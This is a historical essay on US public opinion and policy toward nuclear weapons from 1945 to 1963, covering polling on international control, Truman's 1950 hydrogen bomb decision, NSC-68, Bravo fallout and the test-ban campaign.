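The gap between 17 per cent for control by the Security Council and 67 per cent for a promise never to use the bomb has more to do with the wording of the questions. Gallup asked whether to keep something valuable or hand it to a body that included the Soviet Union. The other question asked about a promise from every great power and did not mention giving up the secret, admitting inspectors or any other concession. When the National Opinion Research Center asked about relying on the world organization to restrain "any country, including our own", opinion split almost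 evenly.

Many people also misunderstood what United Nations control of the bomb would mean. In 1946 a committee of the Social Science Research Council organized a study of public thinking about the bomb, with interviews in June and August, before and after the Bikini tests. Eberhart (1947) described the longer interviews in the *Bulletin*, and the committee's report became a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948). An overwhelming majority opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, but most of these opponents thought it meant giving the secret to foreign countries. A third of the public could not say, even roughly, what the United Nations was for.

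People also answered differently depending on whether America would act alone. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) analysed 131 questions about international control from 39 surveys. In March 1946 a majority supported international control even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. By the end of the year, 68 per cent opposed taking such steps unilaterally. Opinion of Russia had worsened in the meantime, so the questions' wording cannot explain the whole difference. But in November 1946 slightly more people favoured than opposed a one-year pause in making bombs to help the negotiations. Wallace could have campaigned for such a pause, and Graham thinks he lost support by asking for more.

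Graham's evidence can mislead in a similar way. In early 1950, 49 per cent told Gallup that the United States should try again for an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb". After Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, 69 per cent favoured trying for an agreement on both weapons. Only the earlier question required people who said yes to accept a delay to the hydrogen bomb. Graham treats the 20-point difference as a dramatic change of opinion, but some of it probably came from people who wanted both the weapon and the talks.

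### Distrust of Russia

Americans had never been very confident about Soviet cooperation, even during the war. In surveys from July 1942 to September 1945, an average of 48 per cent expected Russia to cooperate with the United States, according to Graham. The average fell to 37 per cent from then until the end of 1946, and to 22 per cent between February 1947 and the Soviet atomic test of 1949. By 1947 more than 70 per cent wanted a firmer policy towards Moscow.

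The earliest figures can easily make the public seem more hostile to Russia than it was. In October 1945, 60 per cent opposed lending Russia six billion dollars, but the same share opposed a loan to Britain. Many people were reluctant to give anything to any foreign country, and this probably affected their answers about the atomic secret too.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 60 per cent of Americans believed by October 1947 that Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity. The first Soviet test came nearly two years later. In another 1947 poll, a majority thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, but a majority was also willing to start an atomic war. Early that year a third of the public thought a treaty for international control had a chance, and by October fewer than 15 per cent called the chances good.

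Still, most people went on supporting negotiations, and proof that the Soviet Union had the bomb briefly made Americans more willing to limit it. After Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, support for talks rose to between 60 and 69 per cent, and in one survey that October slightly more people favoured than opposed sharing the atomic secret. Eight months later, support for talks had fallen back to between 50 and 59 per cent.

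### Believing in a danger and ranking it as urgent

In the Cornell study, 98 per cent of respondents had heard of the bomb, and almost all of them emphasized how destructive it was. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of those who were not worried explained their calm by saying there was no real threat, for example because America alone had the bomb or would find a defence.

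The others said that they were busy, that they could do nothing about it, or that it was someone else's problem. One person accepted that the bomb could destroy cities but left the worrying to the government. Another compared it to living in a country with earthquakes, where there was no use going to bed worried every night.

People can believe in a danger without giving it priority. In October 1945 Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country during the next year. Jobs came first with 42 per cent, followed by strikes and labour troubles with 32 per cent, and only 2 per cent named control of the atomic bomb. Because the question covered only the next year, someone who expected an atomic war in twenty years could sensibly answer "jobs". But politicians face elections every few years, so a danger that voters place beyond the next year puts little pressure on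 them.

The pattern lasted for decades. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) reports that many Americans in the 1980s thought nuclear war likely but seldom ranked it among the country's main problems, except for a few years in the middle of the decade. Schuman and colleagues (1986) asked people why they had not chosen nuclear war as a main problem. The most common explanation was that it was a worry "for the distant future", while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts mattered now.

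Distance is probably only part of the reason, since many people in the 1946 interviews also felt powerless. Fiske, in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, compares the average citizen with antinuclear activists and stresses political efficacy, the sense that one's own actions can make a difference. If she is right, the more overwhelming the scientists' warnings made the bomb sound, the less an ordinary person could imagine doing about it. Some people in 1946 even found the bomb's power comforting, because they thought no government would dare to start a war in which it might be used.

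Russia held the public's attention more easily than the bomb did, because people could follow it in the news from week to week. Graham finds that about 75 per cent of the public took an interest in Russia in 1946, though this had dropped to 45 per cent by 1949. Early in 1947, only 45 per cent had heard of the Baruch Plan.

### Testing and the test ban, 1954 to 1963

In the 1950s pollsters began asking about nuclear tests, and the answers again depended on whether America would stop alone. In April 1954, a few weeks after the Bravo test, 71 per cent wanted the United States to go ahead with its hydrogen bomb tests. The surveys Graham used for this period averaged about 1,500 respondents.

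In March 1955 and February 1956, the National Opinion Research Center asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests. Eighty per cent said no and 15 per cent said yes. Interviewers then asked those who had said no about an agreement in which all countries, including Russia, would stop, and 62 per cent of them, or half of the whole sample, thought it a good idea. Graham adds the 15 per cent who already wanted to stop, reasonably assuming they would have welcomed an agreement too, and arrives at 65 per cent support for a joint ban.

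In the same survey, 80 per cent of Americans supported testing and 65 per cent supported a ban on it, so a newspaper could have reported either result. Across all the questions Graham collected from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60 per cent favoured continued American testing and 67 per cent favoured an agreement to end it.

Public concern about fallout was limited, even as more people learned what it was. The share who could explain something about it rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961. In April 1957, 52 per cent considered it a danger, but in November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was enough radiation in the air to be a danger yet. In most surveys between 1958 and 1963, only 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as a reason for stopping tests or supporting a treaty.

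These figures count against Boyer's view that fear of fallout was crucial to the 1963 treaty, at least if he meant fear among the general public. A worried minority may still have had a large effect by organizing against fallout, but these figures don't measure that.

Opinion on testing also followed what governments were doing. In March 1960, while the United States and the Soviet Union had paused testing, a majority in a Minnesota poll opposed American tests in the atmosphere. No other survey in Graham's collection found a majority opposed. By mid-1961 most people wanted the tests to start again, and in September, after both countries had resumed, 89 per cent of Minnesotans approved of the American decision.

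Graham puts support for ratifying the 1963 treaty at 60 per cent or more. Figures in Terchek (1970), *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty*, suggest that support differed between men and women. In one survey, about 13 per cent of both men and women opposed the treaty, but 22 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women had no opinion or had not heard of it. That leaves at most 65 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in favour.

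In a Harris poll of November 1963, 73 per cent said that Soviet agreement to the test ban treaty did not mean Russia had become more peaceful. Many Americans must therefore have supported a limit on nuclear weapons while still regarding the Soviet Union as a threat.

### How officials followed opinion and tried to change it

Truman committed the United States to international control in the autumn of 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to domestic pressure. Graham agrees, mainly by ruling out other causes. He points out that most of the cabinet was opposed and that the scientists had little access to Truman. He accepts that pressure from Attlee, the British prime minister, was also a cause, since Truman credits it in his memoirs.

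Graham also describes a confidential poll that the State Department ordered in December 1945 at Byrnes's personal request, receiving the results within 24 hours. He thinks the poll strengthened Byrnes's growing support for international control. It cannot explain the original commitment to international control, because Truman had made that public in November.

There is better evidence that the polls limited what Truman would consider. The cabinet had polling on the atomic secret when it discussed Stimson's proposal in September 1945, and Truman later wrote that turning the bomb over to Russia "was not a matter for discussion". After the cabinet's discussion, opponents of the proposal leaked a false story to the press that its supporters wanted to give the secret away. Truman denied it, but from then on anyone who argued for international control had to begin by explaining that they did not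 mean giving away the secret.

Baruch watched public opinion more closely than his opponents did. Zaidi and Dafoe write that in September 1946 he was obsessed with even the smallest shift in support for his plan. He knew that disarmament was popular and asked several times for permission to discuss it, so that the Soviet delegation could not claim the subject. Truman refused, and Molotov raised it that autumn. When one of Baruch's advisers suggested to Gromyko that they end the talks, Baruch told him that they had to continue until the public "generally come to the opinion we have". Graham takes this to mean that Baruch was waiting for Americans to accept that their security depended on building bombs. Americans did come to accept this, though Soviet conduct may have contributed more than Baruch did.

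His team also used the press. In June 1946 it did not want to reject Gromyko's plan openly so early in the talks, so it gave reporters stories, attributed to "anonymous but reliable sources", that the United States could not accept the plan.

Other officials preferred that the public hear less about atomic war. In autumn 1945, Groves shocked a public hearing by saying that such a war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties. The Joint Chiefs were also wary of impressing its horrors on the public. NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper on atomic warfare, avoided the question of whether America would use the bomb first, partly so as not to upset the public. After the Bravo test, the Eisenhower administration tried publicity instead. It released photographs of the first hydrogen bomb test and showed a half-hour film of it on prime-time television.

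According to Graham, officials also wrongly expected public hysteria when they announced the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

Public belief could help start negotiations and could make some offers politically impossible. It had much less effect on the terms, which most people did not know. No one has found evidence that it affected Stalin, who did not face elections. Public belief also cannot explain when agreements came. About 65 per cent of Americans already favoured a joint end to hydrogen bomb tests in 1955, but their government did not sign a test ban until 1963.

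## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

Public opinion played almost no part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, because officials kept the question secret until the last few weeks. A small number of people with access to atomic secrets debated it among themselves. The government's scientific advisers warned that the weapon would endanger all of humanity, but the government went ahead because the Soviet Union might build one too.

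### Truman's divided view

In the spring of 1948, three tests in the Pacific showed that new designs could make atomic bombs much more powerful. When the Atomic Energy Commission briefed Truman, he said he had ordered the use of the bomb once and never wanted to do it again. He added that "until we are sure about peace, there's nothing else to do", and that if Stalin could see one of these explosions there would be no question of another war. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) takes these remarks from Lilienthal's diary.

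On 21 July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of the bombs from the civilian commission to the armed forces. He argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers had to handle a weapon before they could use it well. According to a second record of the meeting, in the National Security Archive's collection, Lilienthal objected that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because its use would have such wide diplomatic consequences.

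Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it wiped out "women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. According to Lilienthal's notes, in the National Security Archive (1948), Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, replied that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

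Truman refused Forrestal's request. In a public statement on 24 July, Truman (1948) called custody of the bombs a proper function of the civil authorities. He had acted on the belief that the bomb was exceptional, so this was a modest policy success for the weapon-as-threat framing. But his decision affected who held the bombs, not how many the country made. That September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order their use, but that nobody should doubt he would if necessary.

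### Why a hydrogen bomb has no fixed maximum size

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, the material can sustain a chain reaction, so a designer has to keep it separated or spread out until firing. The explosion then throws the material apart, which stops the reaction. Both facts make very large fission bombs difficult to build. The largest one the United States tested, in November 1952, released as much energy as 500,000 tons of TNT, more than thirty times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

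A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, in which light nuclei join. In 1949, scientists expected to use deuterium as the fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen found in water. Deuterium fuses only at enormous temperatures, so they planned to ignite it with an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers, thought the bomb would almost certainly also need some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily.

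Deuterium has no critical mass, and it was cheap. If the reaction could spread through the fuel, more fuel would make a bigger explosion. The only limit on the bomb's size was what an aircraft could carry, and a ship could carry far more.

The committee considered a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs. It estimated that such a weapon would destroy 20 to 100 times the area, so one bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city covers only two. It increases roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds, so 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area.

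Nobody yet knew how to build such a weapon. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, and it warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

### The advisers' report

On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission asking for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which officials called "the Super". The commission put the question to the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

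Their report began by calling for urgent studies of how to make more uranium and plutonium, and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not asking the country to disarm. All eight hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid the Super. They agreed that an all-out effort to build it would be wrong "at the present moment", and that the government should explain the matter to the public.

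They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed a majority annex stating that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Because the Super's explosive power had no upper limit, they wrote, it might become "a weapon of genocide", and nobody should ever produce it. They wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building it, and hoped this would set an example. If the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with atomic bombs.

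Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and its existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build one. The annex does not state outright what should happen if Moscow refused, but according to the main report, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi thought instruments could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

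The two men who condemned the weapon most absolutely made the more conditional offer. This was reasonable, because if a hydrogen bomb anywhere endangers everyone, American abstention removes only part of the danger. The majority's position depended much more on the Soviet Union following the American example. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Conant nor Oppenheimer ever gave solid reasons to expect Stalin to do so.

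Oppenheimer later retreated from the majority's wording. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he said the committee had not meant "an unqualified and permanent opposition". He then had to admit that the annex he signed said "never", according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*.

The five commissioners also split. On 9 November, Lilienthal (1949) sent the president their views in *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman*. The table lists them beside those of the other advisers.

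| Advisers | Advice on the hydrogen bomb | How the Soviet response mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Conant, Oppenheimer and four others | Never build it | It did not |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and invite others to do the same | The promise depended on a Soviet one |
| Commissioners Lilienthal and Pike | Do not develop it now | No condition stated |
| Commissioner Smyth | Do not develop it now; offer new talks on control | Failed talks might lead to an early review |
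| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | First approach Moscow in secret about control | If that failed, develop it |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it is feasible | Others could build it whatever America did |

Several opponents of the Super also saw the Soviet Union as the main threat but thought this bomb was a poor defence against it. Lilienthal told Truman that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems, and that building the Super would reinforce this mistake. Conant wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces instead.

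### The case for building it

*Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), dated 25 November, answered Fermi and Rabi almost directly. In it, the commissioner wrote that the weapon was dangerous because of "human behavior", not its physics. On that view, the danger depended on who had the bomb. Strauss also pointed out that some of the same advisers had recommended fusion research in June 1945.

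He and his allies expected the Soviet Union to build the weapon whatever the United States did. Edward Teller, the physicist who had worked longest on the idea, had told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote on 23 November that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Groves's prediction of a long monopoly had just failed, so few officials wanted to rely again on the Soviets being slow.

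In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the Soviet government set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to study a hydrogen bomb, after Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American ideas. Andrei Sakharov, a young member of the group, soon proposed a design with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered a weapon developed. Truman's announcement may have hurried that order, but Soviet research was already under way.

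Both sides in Washington misjudged the timing. The majority annex doubted that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, while Strauss thought they might be close to finishing one. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's layered design in August 1953, with a yield of about 400,000 tons of TNT. In November 1955 it first tested a design it could enlarge almost without limit.

Supporters of the Super also believed that Stalin would not match American restraint. After talking to Conant and Oppenheimer, Acheson could not see why Stalin would. Strauss doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise, and he did not expect moral scruples from "a government of atheists". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the Fermi–Rabi pledge in a letter of some 5,000 words, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President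 Truman*. He objected that the United States had demanded strict inspection since 1946 and would now rely on "a mere paper pledge".

Sakharov agreed with them in his memoirs. He wrote that Stalin and his colleagues would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept working either way. Sakharov knew the programme well but did not take part in Stalin's decisions. His testimony is strong evidence against the majority's hope that Stalin would follow an American example, but weaker evidence about a joint ban, because Washington never proposed one.

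Finally, the Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. To explain why, McMahon calculated that an attacker would need about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one large Super could destroy. With half a dozen Supers for the main industrial areas, he reasoned, the attacker could use its atomic bombs on airfields and prevent retaliation.

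McMahon also accused the advisers of contradicting themselves. He asked why they objected to the Super in particular if it did no more than existing bombs, and how they could doubt its military value if it did much more. The advisers could reply that a weapon may kill many more people without deterring an enemy any better. By McMahon's own figures, Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and atomic bombs could already destroy them. The commission warned Truman that the Super might leave America more exposed than Russia, because an enemy could deliver a very large one by ship.

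The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers had been basically right. He compared the dates and results of the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the United States had done no work on a hydrogen bomb until the Soviet test of 1953, it would have had plenty of time to catch up, and a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime. The American fission bomb tested in 1952 was more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested nine months later.

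York showed that a Soviet lead of a year or two would have been militarily tolerable. But he knew how long the Soviet programme had taken, which Truman did not. Bundy accepted York's technical case but still thought that any president who renounced the weapon unilaterally would have suffered severe political damage when the Soviet Union tested one.

### Truman's decision

Ten days after receiving the commission's letter, Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Their first meeting was so heated that Acheson then negotiated with the other two separately. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' views directly to the president. The scientists who opposed the Super respected the secrecy rules and did little lobbying, which Rabi later regretted.

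A senator had mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but almost nobody noticed. In mid-January newspaper columnists started writing about it, and Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began. By 19 January he was saying that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". Acheson then hurried to produce a report that all three advisers could sign. He removed a paragraph that would have postponed the decision on development, to satisfy Johnson, and added a general review of military and foreign policy, to satisfy Lilienthal.

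The three men met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard about it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", they all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Truman did not read the supporting analysis. Fuchs had confessed to spying four days earlier, too late to affect the decision.

Truman had asked only whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. If his decision depended on that alone, warnings about the danger to humanity could not have changed his mind, because a more destructive weapon would be even more dangerous if only Moscow had it. The advisers needed to offer a way to stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb too, and the majority annex had not done so.

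Truman's formal order was narrower than the newspapers assumed. *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), an archive summary of his letter to Lilienthal, describes an instruction to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

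### NSC-68 and international control

Lilienthal had hoped that the policy review would delay the bomb, but it could not, because Truman ordered the review on the same day that he approved the bomb. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning, led the review, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Truman adopted its conclusions as policy in September, after the Korean War had begun.

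NSC-68 used language from both framings. It warned that every individual faced possible annihilation in a total war and that "civilization itself" was at stake. It concluded that the United States would benefit in the long run if governments could effectively eliminate atomic weapons. But it blamed the crisis on a Soviet design to dominate the world, and it recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It also recommended that the United States stockpile the hydrogen bomb if it proved feasible and useful.

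Its section on international control of atomic energy explained why an agreement had to wait:

1. No control system could keep atomic weapons out of a long war. At best, it could remove them from peacetime arsenals and give warning of a violation.
2. Reliable warning required international ownership of materials and dangerous plants, along with unlimited access to Soviet territory.
3. The Soviet system in its existing form could not survive such openness.
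4. Therefore effective control had to wait for a drastic change in Soviet policy, which probably required a change in the system itself.

The second step came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had also argued that inspection alone would not work. The report presented shared control as a possible way to reduce mistrust gradually, whereas NSC-68 made a reduction in mistrust the condition for control. Under NSC-68, the United States could therefore get rid of the weapon only after the Soviet Union had largely stopped being a rival, when the weapon would also be less dangerous.

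Nitze and his colleagues had practical reasons for caution. An agreement would require the United States to give up many more bombs than the Soviet Union, which would still have its large army. Hidden fissile material also mattered more if a small amount could set off a hydrogen bomb. They wanted any atomic agreement to come with limits on conventional forces and perhaps a wider European settlement. Even if Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons without changing its other policies, they wrote, "we would have to consider very carefully whether we could accept such agreements".

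NSC-68 still wanted the government to keep offering to negotiate, because the public at home and abroad would demand it. It said that for some time any offer of a general settlement could be "only a tactic". This is much clearer evidence of bargaining for appearances than anything in Baruch's instructions. But NSC-68 left room for narrower agreements if the United States could enforce them or detect and answer violations. A ban on testing hydrogen bombs might have met that condition.

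### A ban on the first test

In his 1982 essay, Bundy argued that Truman had missed a chance for this kind of agreement. Each government could have promised not to set off any fusion explosion large enough to enter the atmosphere. Without a test, neither side could be sure it had the weapon, and American aircraft had already detected a Soviet atomic explosion without inspectors on Soviet soil. Scientists could have continued their theoretical work, so the United States would not have fallen far behind if the ban collapsed.

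Bundy admitted that the details came partly from hindsight, but Fermi and Rabi had proposed the essentials in October 1949. According to a New York Review of Books review of Bundy's later book, Rabi wanted something very like a test ban and would have built the bomb only if that effort failed.

Bundy slightly overstated the case when he wrote that nobody had presented Truman with alternatives. In its letter of 9 November, the commission mentioned a conditional pledge, reported that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, and included Dean and Strauss's proposal for a secret approach to Moscow. Truman therefore had the elements of a test ban, but nobody combined them into a plan, and the advisers who wanted to approach Moscow disagreed about the bomb.

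The idea returned in 1952, when the State Department asked a panel of consultants to study disarmament. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the members at a meeting that May, which Nitze also attended. The panel favoured postponing the first American test and exploring a mutual agreement with Moscow not to test. Bush took the case to Acheson, who thought the project had gone too far to stop. Bundy had been the panel's secretary, so he was partly defending his own cause.

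The Defense Department was moving in the opposite direction. A 1952 memorandum in State Department records warned that it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union were the first to have about a hundred deliverable hydrogen bombs.

A test ban would have had serious weaknesses. McMahon had been told that distant instruments would not detect the products of a fusion explosion. That information was wrong, since American scientists later identified fusion in the debris of the 1953 Soviet test. But that explosion was no larger than one from a big fission bomb, so the two governments could have disagreed about which tests broke the agreement. Either could also have prepared a device in secret and tested it as soon as the ban failed. Stalin might have seen the proposal as a way to preserve the American lead in atomic bombs. Bundy himself did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that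 it would have lasted.

The best argument for making the offer is that the United States would have lost very little by it. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until early 1951, so in 1950 the United States could have negotiated for months while its scientists continued their calculations. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have gone ahead with a stronger public case. By 1952 a postponement would have delayed a device that was nearly ready, during an election year and the Korean War. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement, and the device exploded on 1 November with about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

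## Arms control between rivals, from fallout to the treaties of 1963 to 1972

The hydrogen device of November 1952 weighed about 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. Early in 1954 American scientists began testing hydrogen bombs light enough to drop, and the first explosion injured islanders and fishermen around a hundred miles away. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to stop such tests. By 1972 they had also signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and set limits on their missiles and missile defences.

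### Fallout

The United States set off the Bravo bomb on 1 March 1954 on an islet at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, which it governed for the United Nations. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, but got 15. The government still keeps the full explanation secret. Physicists usually blame the lithium-7 in the fuel, which the designers had expected to contribute very little to the explosion.

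Because the bomb exploded at ground level, the fireball pulled up crushed coral, which mixed with radioactive material and came down as ash. American forces moved 236 islanders off nearby atolls but took two days to evacuate Rongelap. When the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, American officials replied that they had no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

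The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping. The navy had drawn the zone to keep enemies from learning about the tests, not to protect health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens. The limit for American atomic workers at the time of the test was 3.9. Aikichi Kuboyama, one of the crew, died that September. Some American officials suspected communist involvement, and the embassy asked Tokyo about the fishermen's politics and whether they listened to communist radio. The Japanese Foreign Ministry found no communist connections.

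Earlier warnings about the bomb had concerned a future war, which anyone who trusted American deterrence could expect never to happen. The fishermen fell ill in peacetime from an American bomb, so deterrence could not have protected them. That spring, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on tests.

Bertrand Russell spoke about the hydrogen bomb on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* treats this broadcast as the origin of a joint statement by scientists, the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), which followed on 9 July. Its eleven signatories wrote as "members of the species Man" and promised to say nothing that would favour either side in the Cold War. They argued that after the Bikini test nobody knew how far lethal dust might spread, and that a war with many hydrogen bombs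 might end the human race.

The signatories, like part of the scientists' movement of the 1940s, saw war itself as the danger and wanted governments to renounce it. But they said they would welcome a ban on hydrogen bombs as a first step, partly because it would reduce each side's fear of a sudden attack like Pearl Harbor.

The manifesto led to a meeting of scientists in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, according to *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a page by the Pugwash organization, which grew out of that meeting. Soviet scientists attended, and the Pugwash conferences became one of the few places where they could regularly discuss weapons with Americans.

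American campaigners focused on nuclear testing. In February 1957 the council of the Federation of American Scientists called a test ban a limited goal, but a "more approachable" one than wider disarmament. That June, a group of 27 prominent citizens formed the committee that became the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. By the summer of 1958 it had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) reported on SANE's first full-page newspaper advertisement, in which 48 signatories called for an immediate end to nuclear explosions.

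The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy said in the title of an April 1958 document that nuclear bombs "can" destroy the country in a war and that tests were endangering health "Right Now". This was a good answer to people who told pollsters that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future.

The most alarming substance in fallout was strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium. It settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the bones and teeth of children who drink it. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested measuring it in the baby teeth that children shed. A citizens' committee in St. Louis took up the idea, and according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the Public Health Service paid for a laboratory.

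The survey's best-known finding is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This finding cannot have led to the 1963 test ban treaty, because children born in 1963 did not begin losing their teeth until about 1969. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* nonetheless includes it among the findings it credits with leading to the treaty. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, did present survey results to the Senate, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* recounts, but they must have come from children born in the 1950s.

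### The case for continuing to test

Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fallout gave people much less radiation than they already received from rocks and cosmic rays. Edward Teller compared the danger to being an ounce overweight. The campaigners answered by considering the total number of deaths. If fallout gave each person one extra chance in 100,000 of dying from cancer, any individual could reasonably ignore the risk, but it would cause 30,000 deaths among the three billion people then alive. The two sides also disagreed about whether very small doses did any harm, which nobody could measure directly.

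The main case for testing was military. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a moratorium because they believed the United States was ahead in weapons technology and Moscow could use a pause to catch up, then break the agreement. They accepted that a pause might bring political benefits but expected these to fade quickly. In June 1957 Teller and Ernest Lawrence conceded that fallout was a problem but offered more tests as the solution, telling Eisenhower that several more years of testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout.

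Opponents also questioned the campaigners' judgement and loyalty. When SANE warned in 1958 that the coming tests would cause thousands of babies to be born malformed, Time's article *THE ATOM* carried the subtitle "How Sane the SANE?" Senator Thomas Dodd later accused the organization of harbouring communists. The reference publisher EBSCO describes SANE co-founder Norman Cousins's response as confused and says the affair damaged SANE's early success.

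### Soviet leaders after Stalin

On 12 March 1954, eleven days after the Bravo test, the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, declared that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. No Soviet leader had spoken publicly of the bomb in this way before. Communist doctrine held that another world war would destroy capitalism and that socialism would survive.

Soviet scientists soon gave their leaders reasons to agree with Malenkov. According to David Holloway, Igor Kurchatov and several colleagues drafted an article that month, which reached Malenkov, Khrushchev and Molotov at the beginning of April. The scientists calculated that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs would make life impossible over the whole globe. The government did not publish the article.

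Malenkov retracted his statement on 26 April, saying that a new war would bring down the capitalist system. At a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev and Molotov attacked the original statement as politically harmful. Molotov thought communists should talk about defeating the bourgeoisie, because people who expected everyone to die would see no point in the struggle. Malenkov lost his post the next month. His rivals used the statement against him in a power struggle that had other causes, so his fall does not show that his colleagues disbelieved him.

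After defeating Malenkov, Khrushchev moved towards his view. In February 1956 he told the party congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. He later told an Egyptian journalist that after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Mao said in Moscow in 1957 that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the rest would live under socialism. In July 1963 the Soviet leadership wrote in an open letter to the Chinese party that the atomic bomb did not observe class distinctions and would destroy everyone within its range.

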